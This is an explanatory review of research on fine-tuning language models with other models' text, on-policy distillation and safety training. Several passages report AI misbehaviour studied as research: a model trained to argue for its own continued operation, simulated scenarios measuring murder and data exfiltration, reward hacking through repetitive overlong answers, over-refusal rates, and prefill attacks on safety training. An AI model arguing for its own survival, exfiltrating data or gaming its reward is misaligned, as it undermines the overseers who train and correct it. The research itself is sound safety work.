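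On that account, the result of SFT also depends on how well the student matches the teacher. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on answers from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen student lost ability on many tasks but improved on some, and it beat the RL models on a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemma got worse on everything outside mathematics. The SFT runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times that of the RL runs, so the size of the updates may explain the losses as much as the source of the text does.

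## Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers

Fine-tuning a student model on another model's answers can weaken the student's reasoning, even when the answers are unrelated to the abilities that suffer. Researchers described this effect in a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which also contains the pirate experiment mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned several student models on various teachers' replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary chat requests, and tested the students on unrelated benchmarks. Most runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

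The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on olympiad problems. The loss varied widely between student-teacher pairs. An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas a competition problem usually takes a long chain of reasoning. Within MATH-500, scores also fell more on the harder problems. Removing Alpaca's simple mathematics from the training data made no difference.

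Each test used only 200 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large drop but not to rank teachers that do similar damage. The researchers considered four explanations and tentatively settled on an unfamiliar reasoning style.

### A weaker teacher

A student model that imitates a less capable teacher may become less capable. Even chat replies could contain evidence of the teacher's ability, and the student might fit them better by copying that level of ability.

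A weak teacher may add to a student's loss of ability, but it is not the main cause. Qwen students also lost ability when they trained on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. The researchers fitted a line relating each student's loss of ability to the gap between its score and the teacher's. The line predicted a substantial loss when the two were equally able, and no loss only when the teacher scored about 13 points higher. The relationship also depended heavily on the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and tended to harm the students trained on their answers. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389, meaning that the gap in scores explained about 15% of the variation in the students' losses.

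De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, reached a similar conclusion by varying which model rewrote a fixed set of answers. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare or, separately, to argue for its own continued operation, and tested it on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The original model scored about 73%. Students trained on their own rewrites scored 67% to 69%, as did students trained on rewrites by the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Students trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 57% to 60%. A teacher's similarity to the student therefore seems to matter more than its strength.

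### Text that is hard to predict

Another possibility is that the student assigns low probability to the teacher's text, and that training on it changes the weights erratically. The usual measure of this improbability is perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. Perplexity is computed on the training text before any training, whereas the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting compares the model before and after training.

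In the LessWrong experiments, perplexity correlated only weakly with the damage. The researchers also trained students on a teacher's continuations of lists of three-digit numbers. The continuations had higher perplexity than the chat replies but caused much less damage.

The number lists show that high perplexity does not always do harm. They are a weaker test of Diao and colleagues' proposal that the harm comes from tokens that contradict a model's confident predictions. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a perplexity of 10 on the next digit, but it has no confident prediction for training to overturn. A teacher's prose may have a lower average perplexity and still contain many tokens that contradict confident predictions.

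De la Fuente and Conmy found some support for this narrower idea. In their comparison of rewriters, training did more damage when the rewritten answers were less probable under the student model, although the rewriters also differed in other ways. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude Opus, which reduced its GPQA score from about 70% to 48%. When they left the 5% of tokens that were least probable under the original Qwen out of the loss, the score was 63%. The benefit was smaller when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA: leaving out those tokens raised the score from 50.5% to 56.6%. The omitted tokens may also be the ones that carry Claude's style, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

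### Noise in the weights

Fine-tuning might also act like random noise added to the weights, which would make the model worse at everything. To test this, the LessWrong researchers trained each student on an equal mix of its own answers and a teacher's. A tag in the system prompt marked the student's answers as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. After training, the students did worse on the benchmarks in mode B but not in mode A.

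The students had learned a way of answering that they used in only one mode, and their original ability was still available. Random damage to the weights would have affected both modes. The same separation appeared in two Qwen models when the researchers trained all the weights. But full training made Llama 70B worse in both modes, possibly because it could not easily distinguish its own answers from those of its teacher, Llama 8B.

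### An unfamiliar reasoning style

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the student adopts the teacher's reasoning style (its habitual phrases, steps, checks and notation) but uses it badly. For example, Qwen models usually lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on chat replies from Llama 8B. Developers had used RL to improve Qwen's reasoning in its own style, so it had little training in Llama's.

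The researchers consider the ease of recovery their best evidence that the students had kept their mathematical ability. They took students that had trained on Llama 8B's replies and fine-tuned them on a few chat replies that the same students had written before that training. This usually restored their mathematics scores quickly, although the chat replies were unrelated to the benchmarks. So little text could hardly have taught the students mathematics again.

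*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) found a similar recovery after a different kind of damage. Sheikh first trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base about eight times on each of 579 of its own solutions, which made its reasoning fragile. Twenty further updates on human-written instructions, at a high learning rate, cut its accuracy on competition problems from 95.4% to 59.3%. A comparison model trained only once on each of a larger set of solutions lost no accuracy. Sheikh then trained the damaged model for twenty updates on the base model's replies to chat prompts. These replies showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, yet training on them closed 98% of the gap to the comparison model.

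Quick recovery shows that the ability survived, but not that style suppressed it, because answer length could also explain the loss. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small models on new facts, using answers of about 30 tokens. The models' median response to IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. Their scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, which was scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Learning to be brief would thus produce much the same pattern of losses as learning an unfamiliar style, although IFEval scores fell sharply here and mostly held up in the LessWrong experiments.

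Two further tests in the LessWrong post address the reasoning itself more directly. One used prefilling, which means placing text at the start of a model's response as if the model had written it. The researchers took a Qwen student trained on Llama's replies and prefilled its responses with the openings of answers by the original Qwen. The student's accuracy rose as the openings got longer. Such openings can give away part of the solution, so the researchers also gave them to Llama models, which improved much more slowly. The Qwen student therefore seems to have benefited from returning to its own style as well as from the content.

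The other test used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a separate written reasoning stage. The researchers trained them on the teacher's replies with reasoning turned off, then turned it on for the benchmarks. These models lost less, as the style explanation predicts, because they solved the problems in the reasoning stage, which the training had left out.

This protection depends on how the training examples represent the missing reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B on chemistry examples in which the reasoning section was empty or absent. The model got better at chemistry questions but soon stopped producing valid reasoning. Leaving the empty section out of the loss, or training only on the response, preserved the model's reasoning.

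The LessWrong researchers also tried showing the student ten of the teacher's answers in the system prompt during training, then removing them for the tests. This is meant to make the student associate the teacher's style with that prompt rather than adopt it generally. The method helped Qwen 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but did less for Llama 70B and Qwen 4B. Using ten answers from a Qwen model instead never helped.

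### Separating style from content

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tried to keep a teacher's ideas while removing its style. The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, which is better at programming. Their method, TESSY, has the two models take turns writing each solution. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see," and the teacher writes the parts that solve the problem. Small classifiers determine where each turn ends, and the student writes the final answer. The table compares TESSY with other ways of producing answers to the same 80,000 programming questions, by the percentage of problems solved on two coding benchmarks.

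| Training text | LiveCodeBench V5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Teacher's text | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Half teacher's samples, half student's | 45.5 | 11.9 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| Student's text, written from a reference answer | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| Student's text, best of five samples | 54.6 | 18.3 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 25.4 |

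The teacher wrote more than three-quarters of the tokens in the TESSY data, yet the student improved. This is good evidence that much of a teacher's text can be useful if the rest matches the student. But style may not account for the whole gain. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the teacher and student writing together scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher alone, which caught up only with a limit of 64,000. TESSY may have helped partly by teaching shorter reasoning, since the student was also limited to 40,000 tokens in the tests.

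The results for the teacher's final answers fit the style explanation less well. When the student wrote all the reasoning and the teacher wrote only the final answer, the LiveCodeBench score fell further than when the teacher wrote both. The same training lowered scores on three mathematics benchmarks by between 0.4 and 4.7 points. In programming, the final answer contains the program itself, which may be why who writes it matters more there.

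### Another author or another prompt

Text by another model usually differs from on-policy data in two ways: the student didn't write it, and would be unlikely to produce it under the training prompt. The pirate control in the LessWrong experiment separates the two by training each model under its ordinary prompt on its own pirate answers, which it wrote but would be unlikely to produce under that prompt. For comparison, each model was also trained on its own normal answers.

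The pirate data caused little or no loss except on IFEval, which directly penalizes some features of pirate talk. So a model can train on pirate talk and still reason as well as before. This suggests that the damage in the main experiments came from which model wrote the answers rather than from the mismatched prompt.

The control also narrows what "style" can mean. Talking like a pirate changes the tone drastically, but the model may keep its usual steps, checks and layout. The control doesn't rule out the explanation based on surprising tokens either. Once an answer has begun with "Arr, matey," the model can predict most of what follows, so pirate text may contain fewer surprising tokens than a teacher's ordinary prose.

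De la Fuente and Conmy's rewrites are a second case in which off-policy text written by the student did less harm than text written by another model. But training on a student's own text can still do harm. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, the student wrote its reasoning and answer after seeing a reference answer from the teacher. Training on this text, without the reference answer in the prompt, lowered the student's score by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.5 on OJBench. Huang and colleagues suggest that the procedure teaches shortcuts. A model that has seen the answer has less need to explore or check its work, and it may then learn to skip those steps when it hasn't seen the answer. A different prompt can therefore do harm if it changes the model's reasoning and not just its wording.

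### Mixing in the model's own text

If a student's own chat replies can repair the damage afterwards, they might also prevent it. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on the Qwen3-32B model that lost 22 points on GPQA. The model had been trained on 9,963 answers in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make Qwen less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. They measured misbehavior as the average rate at which the model committed murder or exfiltrated data in simulated scenarios. To preserve the model's reasoning, they mixed in 2,956 of Qwen's own replies to generic prompts, about 23% of the combined data.

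| Training data | GPQA (%) | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-32B) | 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's philosophy answers | 48.0 | 2–3 |
| The same, with Qwen's generic replies mixed in | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| The same, with Qwen's generic replies afterwards | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| The same, with Claude Sonnet's generic replies mixed in | 38.9 | 1.0 |
| Philosophy answers written by Qwen | 60.6 | 12.1 |

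Mixing in Qwen's replies from the start restored nearly all the lost accuracy and kept the new behavior, while training on them afterwards restored the accuracy but erased the behavior. Sonnet's replies to the same prompts did not help, so the benefit came from Qwen having written the replies, not from the variety of the prompts. The result from mixing held across three runs, but the Sonnet comparison is a single run, and the run with replies added afterwards came from a separate series of experiments.

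Part of the original drop in accuracy came from the model failing to finish its answers. In a version that trained all the weights, the model gave a readable final answer to about 71% of the GPQA questions after training on Claude's answers alone, and to about 96% with Qwen's replies mixed in. On the questions it did finish, the model trained only on Claude's answers was still less accurate than the original model, so better formatting could not have recovered all the lost accuracy.

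Shi and colleagues found that who wrote the answers mattered less. Fine-tuning on new facts alone lowered scores on five general benchmarks by an average of 28.1 points. Adding general instructions with answers from an existing dataset reduced the loss to 7.5 points, and replacing those answers with the model's own reduced it to 3.1. Most of the improvement came from including general instructions with full-length answers, regardless of who wrote them. Length alone does not explain the remaining advantage of the model's own answers. Models trained with the dataset's answers wrote mathematics solutions of normal length but lost 4.3 points on MATH-500, compared with 0.3 points when trained with their own answers.

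Mixing did not work for Huang and colleagues, whose student still lost almost 10 points on LiveCodeBench when half of the samples were its own. This may be because the teacher's samples and the tests were both about programming. De la Fuente and Conmy's student was trained on Claude's style for philosophical prompts and its own style for generic ones, and it may have learned to match its style to the type of prompt, as in the experiment with modes A and B. They did not test its reasoning on prompts like those in the philosophy data, and they acknowledge that it might still be worse on them.

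### How lasting and how common the damage is

Not every model recovered fully in the LessWrong experiments. When the researchers trained all the weights, Qwen models regained their full scores after a little training on their own text, but Llama 70B did not. RL on olympiad problems also restored only some of the students. The researchers then let a damaged Qwen 30B try each olympiad problem up to 64 times. The gap to the original model narrowed with more attempts but never fully closed, which suggests that the damaged model could still find many of the solutions, but less often.

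The damage also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Small learning rates limited forgetting for Lin and colleagues and for Joshi and colleagues, but De la Fuente and Conmy's model still lost about 20 points on GPQA when they trained all its weights at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, performance outside the training subject can fall at first and then recover with longer training on a teacher's reasoning, so a short run may overstate the harm.

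Some students benefit from a teacher's text without any of these precautions. In Huang and colleagues' study, the same GPT-OSS solutions that harmed Qwen3-8B improved Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also improved Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet been trained as a reasoning model and so had less reasoning ability to lose, but it still ended up well below the finished Qwen3-8B.

The choice of test can also hide the damage. Sheikh fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base for one epoch on 8,544 instructions with human-written answers, and its accuracy on competition problems barely changed, from 94.7% to 94.5%. But in that test, Sheikh started every response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning. After a shorter run on the same kind of data at three times the learning rate, the model still solved 95.6% of the problems with the marker. Without it, the model no longer started reasoning and solved at most about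 a third of the problems.

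## Distillation on the student's own text, and its use in safety training

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token. The student therefore trains in the situations it creates, as in DAgger, and gets much denser feedback than in RL, where a whole answer usually gets a single reward. It also never has to imitate an unfamiliar style word for word. But the method depends on the teacher being a good judge of text that it might never have written.

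### Grading each token

The student first samples an answer to a prompt. The teacher then processes the same prompt and answer in a single pass, and computes the probability it would have given to each token in turn. If p is the student's probability and q the teacher's, the reward for token yₜ after prompt x is:

rₜ = ln q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

An RL-style update then makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The average of −rₜ over the student's next-token distribution at position t is the reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), so training reduces this divergence one position at a time.

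Suppose a student answers a question about the capital of Australia with "Probably Sydney."

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.01 | −4.25 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Almost all of the penalty falls on "Sydney." The period gets a small positive reward, even though it completes a wrong answer, because the teacher grades each token only as a continuation of the text before it. Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and ignored melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning most heavily. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed predictably from what the student had already written.

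The method has two main forerunners, both from 2023. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al.) compared several loss functions for grading the student, and *MiniLLM* (Gu et al.) used reverse KL. Qwen3's developers then adopted the method, and Thinking Machines set out to replicate their results in October 2025. Some versions compare the student's and teacher's full distributions at each position, instead of only their probabilities for the sampled token. These can use forward or reverse KL, and the training is still on-policy because the student writes the text before each position.

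### Cost and accuracy

The Qwen team started from a student that solved 55.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. RL raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation, applied to the same student, reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

For its replication, Thinking Machines first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from QwQ-32B, which brought it to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with SFT alone would have taken about 2 million prompts. By this estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them. Both ratios depend on extrapolating the SFT curve well beyond the measured range.

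A second experiment compared the method with RL more directly. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less computation in total. This saving is available only once the teacher has been trained with RL. The company interprets the result as evidence that RL uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that teaching a model the strategy afterward takes much less.

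Dense grading also lets the student learn more from each prompt. When the company trained on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 sampled answers per step, the student came close to its teacher's score on the whole competition. With RL, repeating one problem often just teaches the model to memorize the final answer.

### Restoring lost behavior

Thinking Machines also used the method to repair a model after off-policy training. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. To protect the model's chat skills, it mixed in Qwen3-8B's own replies to general prompts, which worked better than replies by the larger Qwen3-32B. No mixture fully preserved the model's ability to follow instructions, so the company then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

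| Model | Questions on company documents (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

Distillation restored most of the lost instruction-following, and the model kept its new knowledge. But in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, later training on a model's own generic replies erased the behavior the researchers wanted to keep. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the contrasting results to on-policy data alone, since one concerned factual knowledge and the other a disposition.

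Another option is ordinary SFT on a fixed set of answers written by the original model. As described earlier, however, Qwen3-32B drifted and got worse when it trained on its own samples this way. Gradually lowering the learning rate stopped the decline but did not recover the lost performance.

Distillation behaves differently from SFT because of its reward formula. If student and teacher are identical, every reward is ln 1 = 0, so the student doesn't change, whichever tokens it samples. SFT fits the model to whatever it sampled. Suppose a model answers A or B with equal probability, and seven of ten sampled answers are A. SFT on those ten answers moves the model toward 70% A, and nothing in the data corrects this. Under distillation from the original model, a student that had drifted to 70% A would get a reward of ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.34 for A and ln(0.5/0.3) = +0.51 for B, which would return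 it to an even split.

### A model as its own teacher

Distillation usually needs a second, better model. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) remove that need with self-distillation, the method that Joshi and colleagues compared with SFT. The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student sees only a question, while the teacher's prompt also contains an expert's answer, followed by a request to respond in its own way. This lets the student learn from a demonstration without having to imitate its wording.

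This works only if the teacher gives good answers while staying close to the student. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 42% of questions about using software tools on its own and 100% with a demonstration. A perfect score is expected when the prompt contains a correct answer, but the researchers also checked 50 of the teacher's responses by hand and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's distribution was 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

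The table shows accuracy on the new task, then the average score on six older benchmarks. The third row gives results for SFT followed by Thinking Machines' repair procedure.

| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
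| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation did best on every new task and lost at most one point on the old ones. The comparison probably exaggerates how much forgetting SFT must cause, because the researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, and Joshi and colleagues found that this can miss settings that cause far less forgetting. But choosing settings this way does not explain why self-distillation also learned the new tasks better.

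To test whether a good teacher is enough without on-policy text, Shenfeld and colleagues had the same teacher write a fixed set of answers to the tool-use questions, then trained the student on them, once with SFT and once with a KL loss. Both versions outperformed a student trained with SFT on the original demonstrations, but neither matched on-policy training. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the source of the text matters, although it covers only one task.

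Self-distillation also taught the model new facts. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, which the model had never seen, and wrote questions about them. SFT on the questions and answers reached 80% accuracy, and self-distillation reached 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%. The teacher needed both the article and the answer in its prompt, because when it had only the article, the student reached only 75% on the direct questions.

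In one experiment, self-distillation also reduced the problem of short answers described in the previous section. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, was trained on medical questions whose answers contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation kept the responses near 4,200 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

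Self-distillation requires a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3B model, but better by about 4 points with a 7B model and 7 points with a 14B model. It took about four times as long as SFT to run. The researchers struggled to use it to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons at length, which requires a larger change of behavior. Students sometimes copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", when the student's prompt included no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

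### Safety training

Safety training is a useful test of these methods because developers want to change one narrow behavior and leave the rest alone. Models that learn to refuse harmful requests often get worse at reasoning, which researchers call the safety tax. They may also start to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

Fu, Yu and colleagues, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (May 2026), suspected that off-policy training was partly to blame. They compared three methods on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from SafeChain, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, for all three.

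In the first method, the models trained on the answers in SafeChain, which came from a different model with 70 billion parameters. The second, ThinkSafe, has each model write its own training data. The model answers harmful requests with an added instruction to refuse, a classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest with the instruction removed. This text is off-policy but not off-model, like the pirate answers described earlier.

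The third method is OPSA, a form of self-distillation that the group developed. The student answers each request under its ordinary prompt, and a frozen copy of the model, with a safety instruction in its prompt, grades the answer. For harmless requests, the copy's instruction is to be helpful instead. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Training | Harmful replies (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning score |
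|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| Another model's answers (SafeChain) | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| Own fixed answers (ThinkSafe) | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| Own graded samples (OPSA) | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

OPSA generally gave the fewest harmful replies and lost almost no reasoning ability. But it over-refused more than ThinkSafe on one model (11.9% against 4.6%) and gave harmful replies slightly more often on another. Its advantage in reasoning came mostly from one programming test and one set of science questions, while the methods' scores on the two mathematics tests differed by less than 2 points on average.

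ThinkSafe and OPSA also differ in more than the source of the text. ThinkSafe raises the probability of fixed tokens, whereas OPSA matches the teacher's full distribution at each position. Fu and colleagues chose OPSA's safety instruction from 30 candidates by looking for the one that most often turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. Among three instructions with success rates between 9% and 78%, the more effective ones always led to safer students. A version of OPSA that graded a fixed set of the model's answers would have isolated the effect of fresh samples, as the offline control did for tool use.

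The OPSA paper attributes the method's advantage to where the teacher and student disagree. On harmful requests, most of the disagreement falls in the first ten tokens, on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". SFT spreads its loss over the whole answer, while a KL loss produces little change wherever the two models already agree. If this is right, OPSA should be especially good at resisting attacks on the start of an answer. When attackers started the model's reply with compliant words, ThinkSafe's 1.5B model complied 14.3% of the time and OPSA's 3.6%, and two of the OPSA models never complied. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models when the attacker kept revising its request.

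### Training on fewer tokens

If safety depends on a few tokens, training on the rest may be unnecessary or even harmful. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by having a student begin its answer to a harmful request and a teacher finish it. The longer the student's opening, the less often the teacher ended with a safe answer. Grades on late tokens therefore come from a teacher that is less likely to bring the answer back to safety.

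EOPSA at first samples only the opening 128 tokens of each answer, and moves to longer openings once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of them. It also trains only on tokens where the two models' preferences suggest a change of direction, such as when the student would continue with "First" and the teacher with "But". On Qwen3-1.7B, this left about 7 tokens per answer to train on, out of several hundred. Ordinary self-distillation made the model respond safely to 83.5% of harmful requests. Limiting the length raised this to 86.1%, selecting tokens to 89.2%, and doing both to 91.2%.

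Liu and colleagues also reran the earlier methods and STAR-1 on three models. STAR-1 uses SFT on a small set of safety demonstrations from outside the model. OPSA looks weaker in the averages.

| Training | Harmful replies (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 0.9 | 68.0 |
| Outside demonstrations (STAR-1) | 9.0 | 21.7 | 65.4 |
| ThinkSafe | 19.0 | 3.2 | 66.4 |
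| OPSA | 7.1 | 9.9 | 66.4 |
| EOPSA | 4.9 | 9.0 | 67.6 |

OPSA was again much safer than ThinkSafe, but here it over-refused three times as often and preserved reasoning no better. The evidence that on-policy training makes models safer is thus more consistent than the evidence that it reduces the safety tax. Among models trained on outside demonstrations, those trained on SafeChain's answers rarely over-refused but stayed unsafe, while those trained on STAR-1 were safe but refused about a fifth of harmless requests. The content of the demonstrations may therefore matter as much as who wrote them.

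*SafeSteer*, published in June 2026 by Li, An and colleagues, limits the change in another way. The researchers compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and derived a direction associated with refusal. They made the teacher by adding this direction to the activations at one layer, rather than by giving the model a special instruction. This teacher refuses all requests, including harmless ones. The student answers 100 harmful requests, and training matches it to the teacher only on the probabilities of 50 tokens related to refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical".

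On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced harmful replies from 4.6% to 1.5%, and the average score on five general benchmarks stayed about the same (68.9 before, 69.2 after). On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful replies fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. When the researchers matched the whole vocabulary instead of the 50 tokens, scores on mathematics and programming fell by a further 2 to 4 points on the Llama models but by less than 1 point on the Qwen models. A poor choice of tokens can also make a model much less safe. In one variant, the selected tokens were mainly paragraph breaks, and the share of successful attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 1% to 75% on one benchmark.

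None of the twelve benchmarks in SafeSteer's main comparison measures over-refusal, which is a serious gap for a method whose teacher refuses everything. One benchmark uses ordinary requests, so its scores would drop sharply if the model refused most requests, and they fell by only 1 to 2 points. But it does not test whether the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Teachers that misjudge the student's text

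The loss of reliability that EOPSA found in safety training also occurs in mathematics. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut long student solutions at various points and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. The teacher's continuations were correct more often than the student's by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but by only 2 points after 16,000. A teacher that can hardly improve on the student from a given point is unlikely to give useful grades there.

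Student models did best when the researchers capped the students' answers at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With caps of 10,000 or 15,000, training went well at first and then collapsed. In the 15,000-token run, the student's word choices first became erratic at the ends of its answers, and the problem spread toward the beginning as training continued.

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a teacher can give high scores to repetitive nonsense. Once a student has repeated a sentence several times, another repetition is the most probable continuation under the teacher too, even though the teacher would rarely have started such a loop.

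In principle, the token that starts a loop should be penalized for what follows. The exact gradient of the reverse KL does this by adding the rewards of all later tokens to each token's own reward. But this makes the updates very noisy. In the worst case, their variance grows with the fourth power of the answer's length, compared with the square if each token's update uses only its own reward. Most implementations, including Thinking Machines', take the second approach, which biases the gradient but makes training more stable.

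As a result, a student can do badly while its training appears to go well. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. The loss curve looked like that of a successful run. The student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its answers reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

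The cause was present before training. When the researchers ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's average reward per token, the overlong and repetitive ones ranked highest. For example, if an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens has an average reward of −0.2, adding 7,000 repeated tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.034. Since most rewards are negative, training mainly makes tokens less likely, and it suppresses the repeated ones least.

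Cui and colleagues classify the collapse as reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its developers wanted. This can happen because the reverse-KL reward grades individual tokens, which can score well even in text that the teacher would not have produced. Thinking Machines had called the reward "unhackable" because a low KL always means behavior to which the teacher assigns high probability, which is true when the student's whole distribution matches the teacher's. Excluding answers that reached the length limit reduced the problem and improved average accuracy by 3.1 points.

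Some misjudgments occur because the two models may divide the same text into different tokens. If the student writes the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens and the teacher would have divided it differently, the teacher penalizes a correct marker. In a mathematics experiment in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, ignoring such tokens raised the student's average over five tests from 36.4% to 40.7%. Comparing the models on the teacher's most probable tokens, instead of only the sampled one, gave 41.7% without ignoring the mismatched tokens. Most of each gain came from two competitions with 30 problems each, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

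### Incompatible teachers and students

A stronger teacher can also fail to improve the student. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with two teachers. The first was JustRL-1.5B, which is the same 1.5B model after further training with RL, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and this teacher. The second was a 7B model from the student's own family, and the student did not improve with it even though it scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

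A second test used JustRL-1.5B as the student. It lost all its gains from RL when its teacher was the 1.5B model it had been trained from, and it fell to the same level with the 7B teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student. On-policy distillation makes a student resemble its teacher, even in habits that are worse than the student's own.

The researchers conclude that student and teacher need similar ways of reasoning, which they measure by how often the same tokens appear among both models' 16 most probable ones. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% in the successful run and stagnated in the failed one. They also conclude that the teacher must have learned something that the student's training did not cover. The 1.5B and 7B models had learned from the same data, so the larger one may have had little to add.

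Both explanations are plausible but incomplete. The failed teacher's grades distinguished correct whole answers from incorrect ones about as well as the successful teacher's did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.73 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers suggest that the failed teacher's grades for individual tokens pushed the student in conflicting directions and largely canceled out, but did not test this.

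### Starting with the teacher's text

Grading cannot help a student with an answer it never attempts. Cui and colleagues examined two successful on-policy distillation runs with the same 1.5B student, looking for signs that the training let it solve new problems. Training made correct answers much more frequent, but this advantage shrank with more attempts per problem. The researchers sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and checked doubtful solutions by hand. The original student solved 73 competition problems, and the trained students solved 65 and 63 of those 73 and no others.

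This limit may be partly because both teachers were RL-trained versions of the student. In Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation experiments, the teacher had an expert's answer to every training question, which the student lacked, and the advantage over the original model persisted through 128 attempts.

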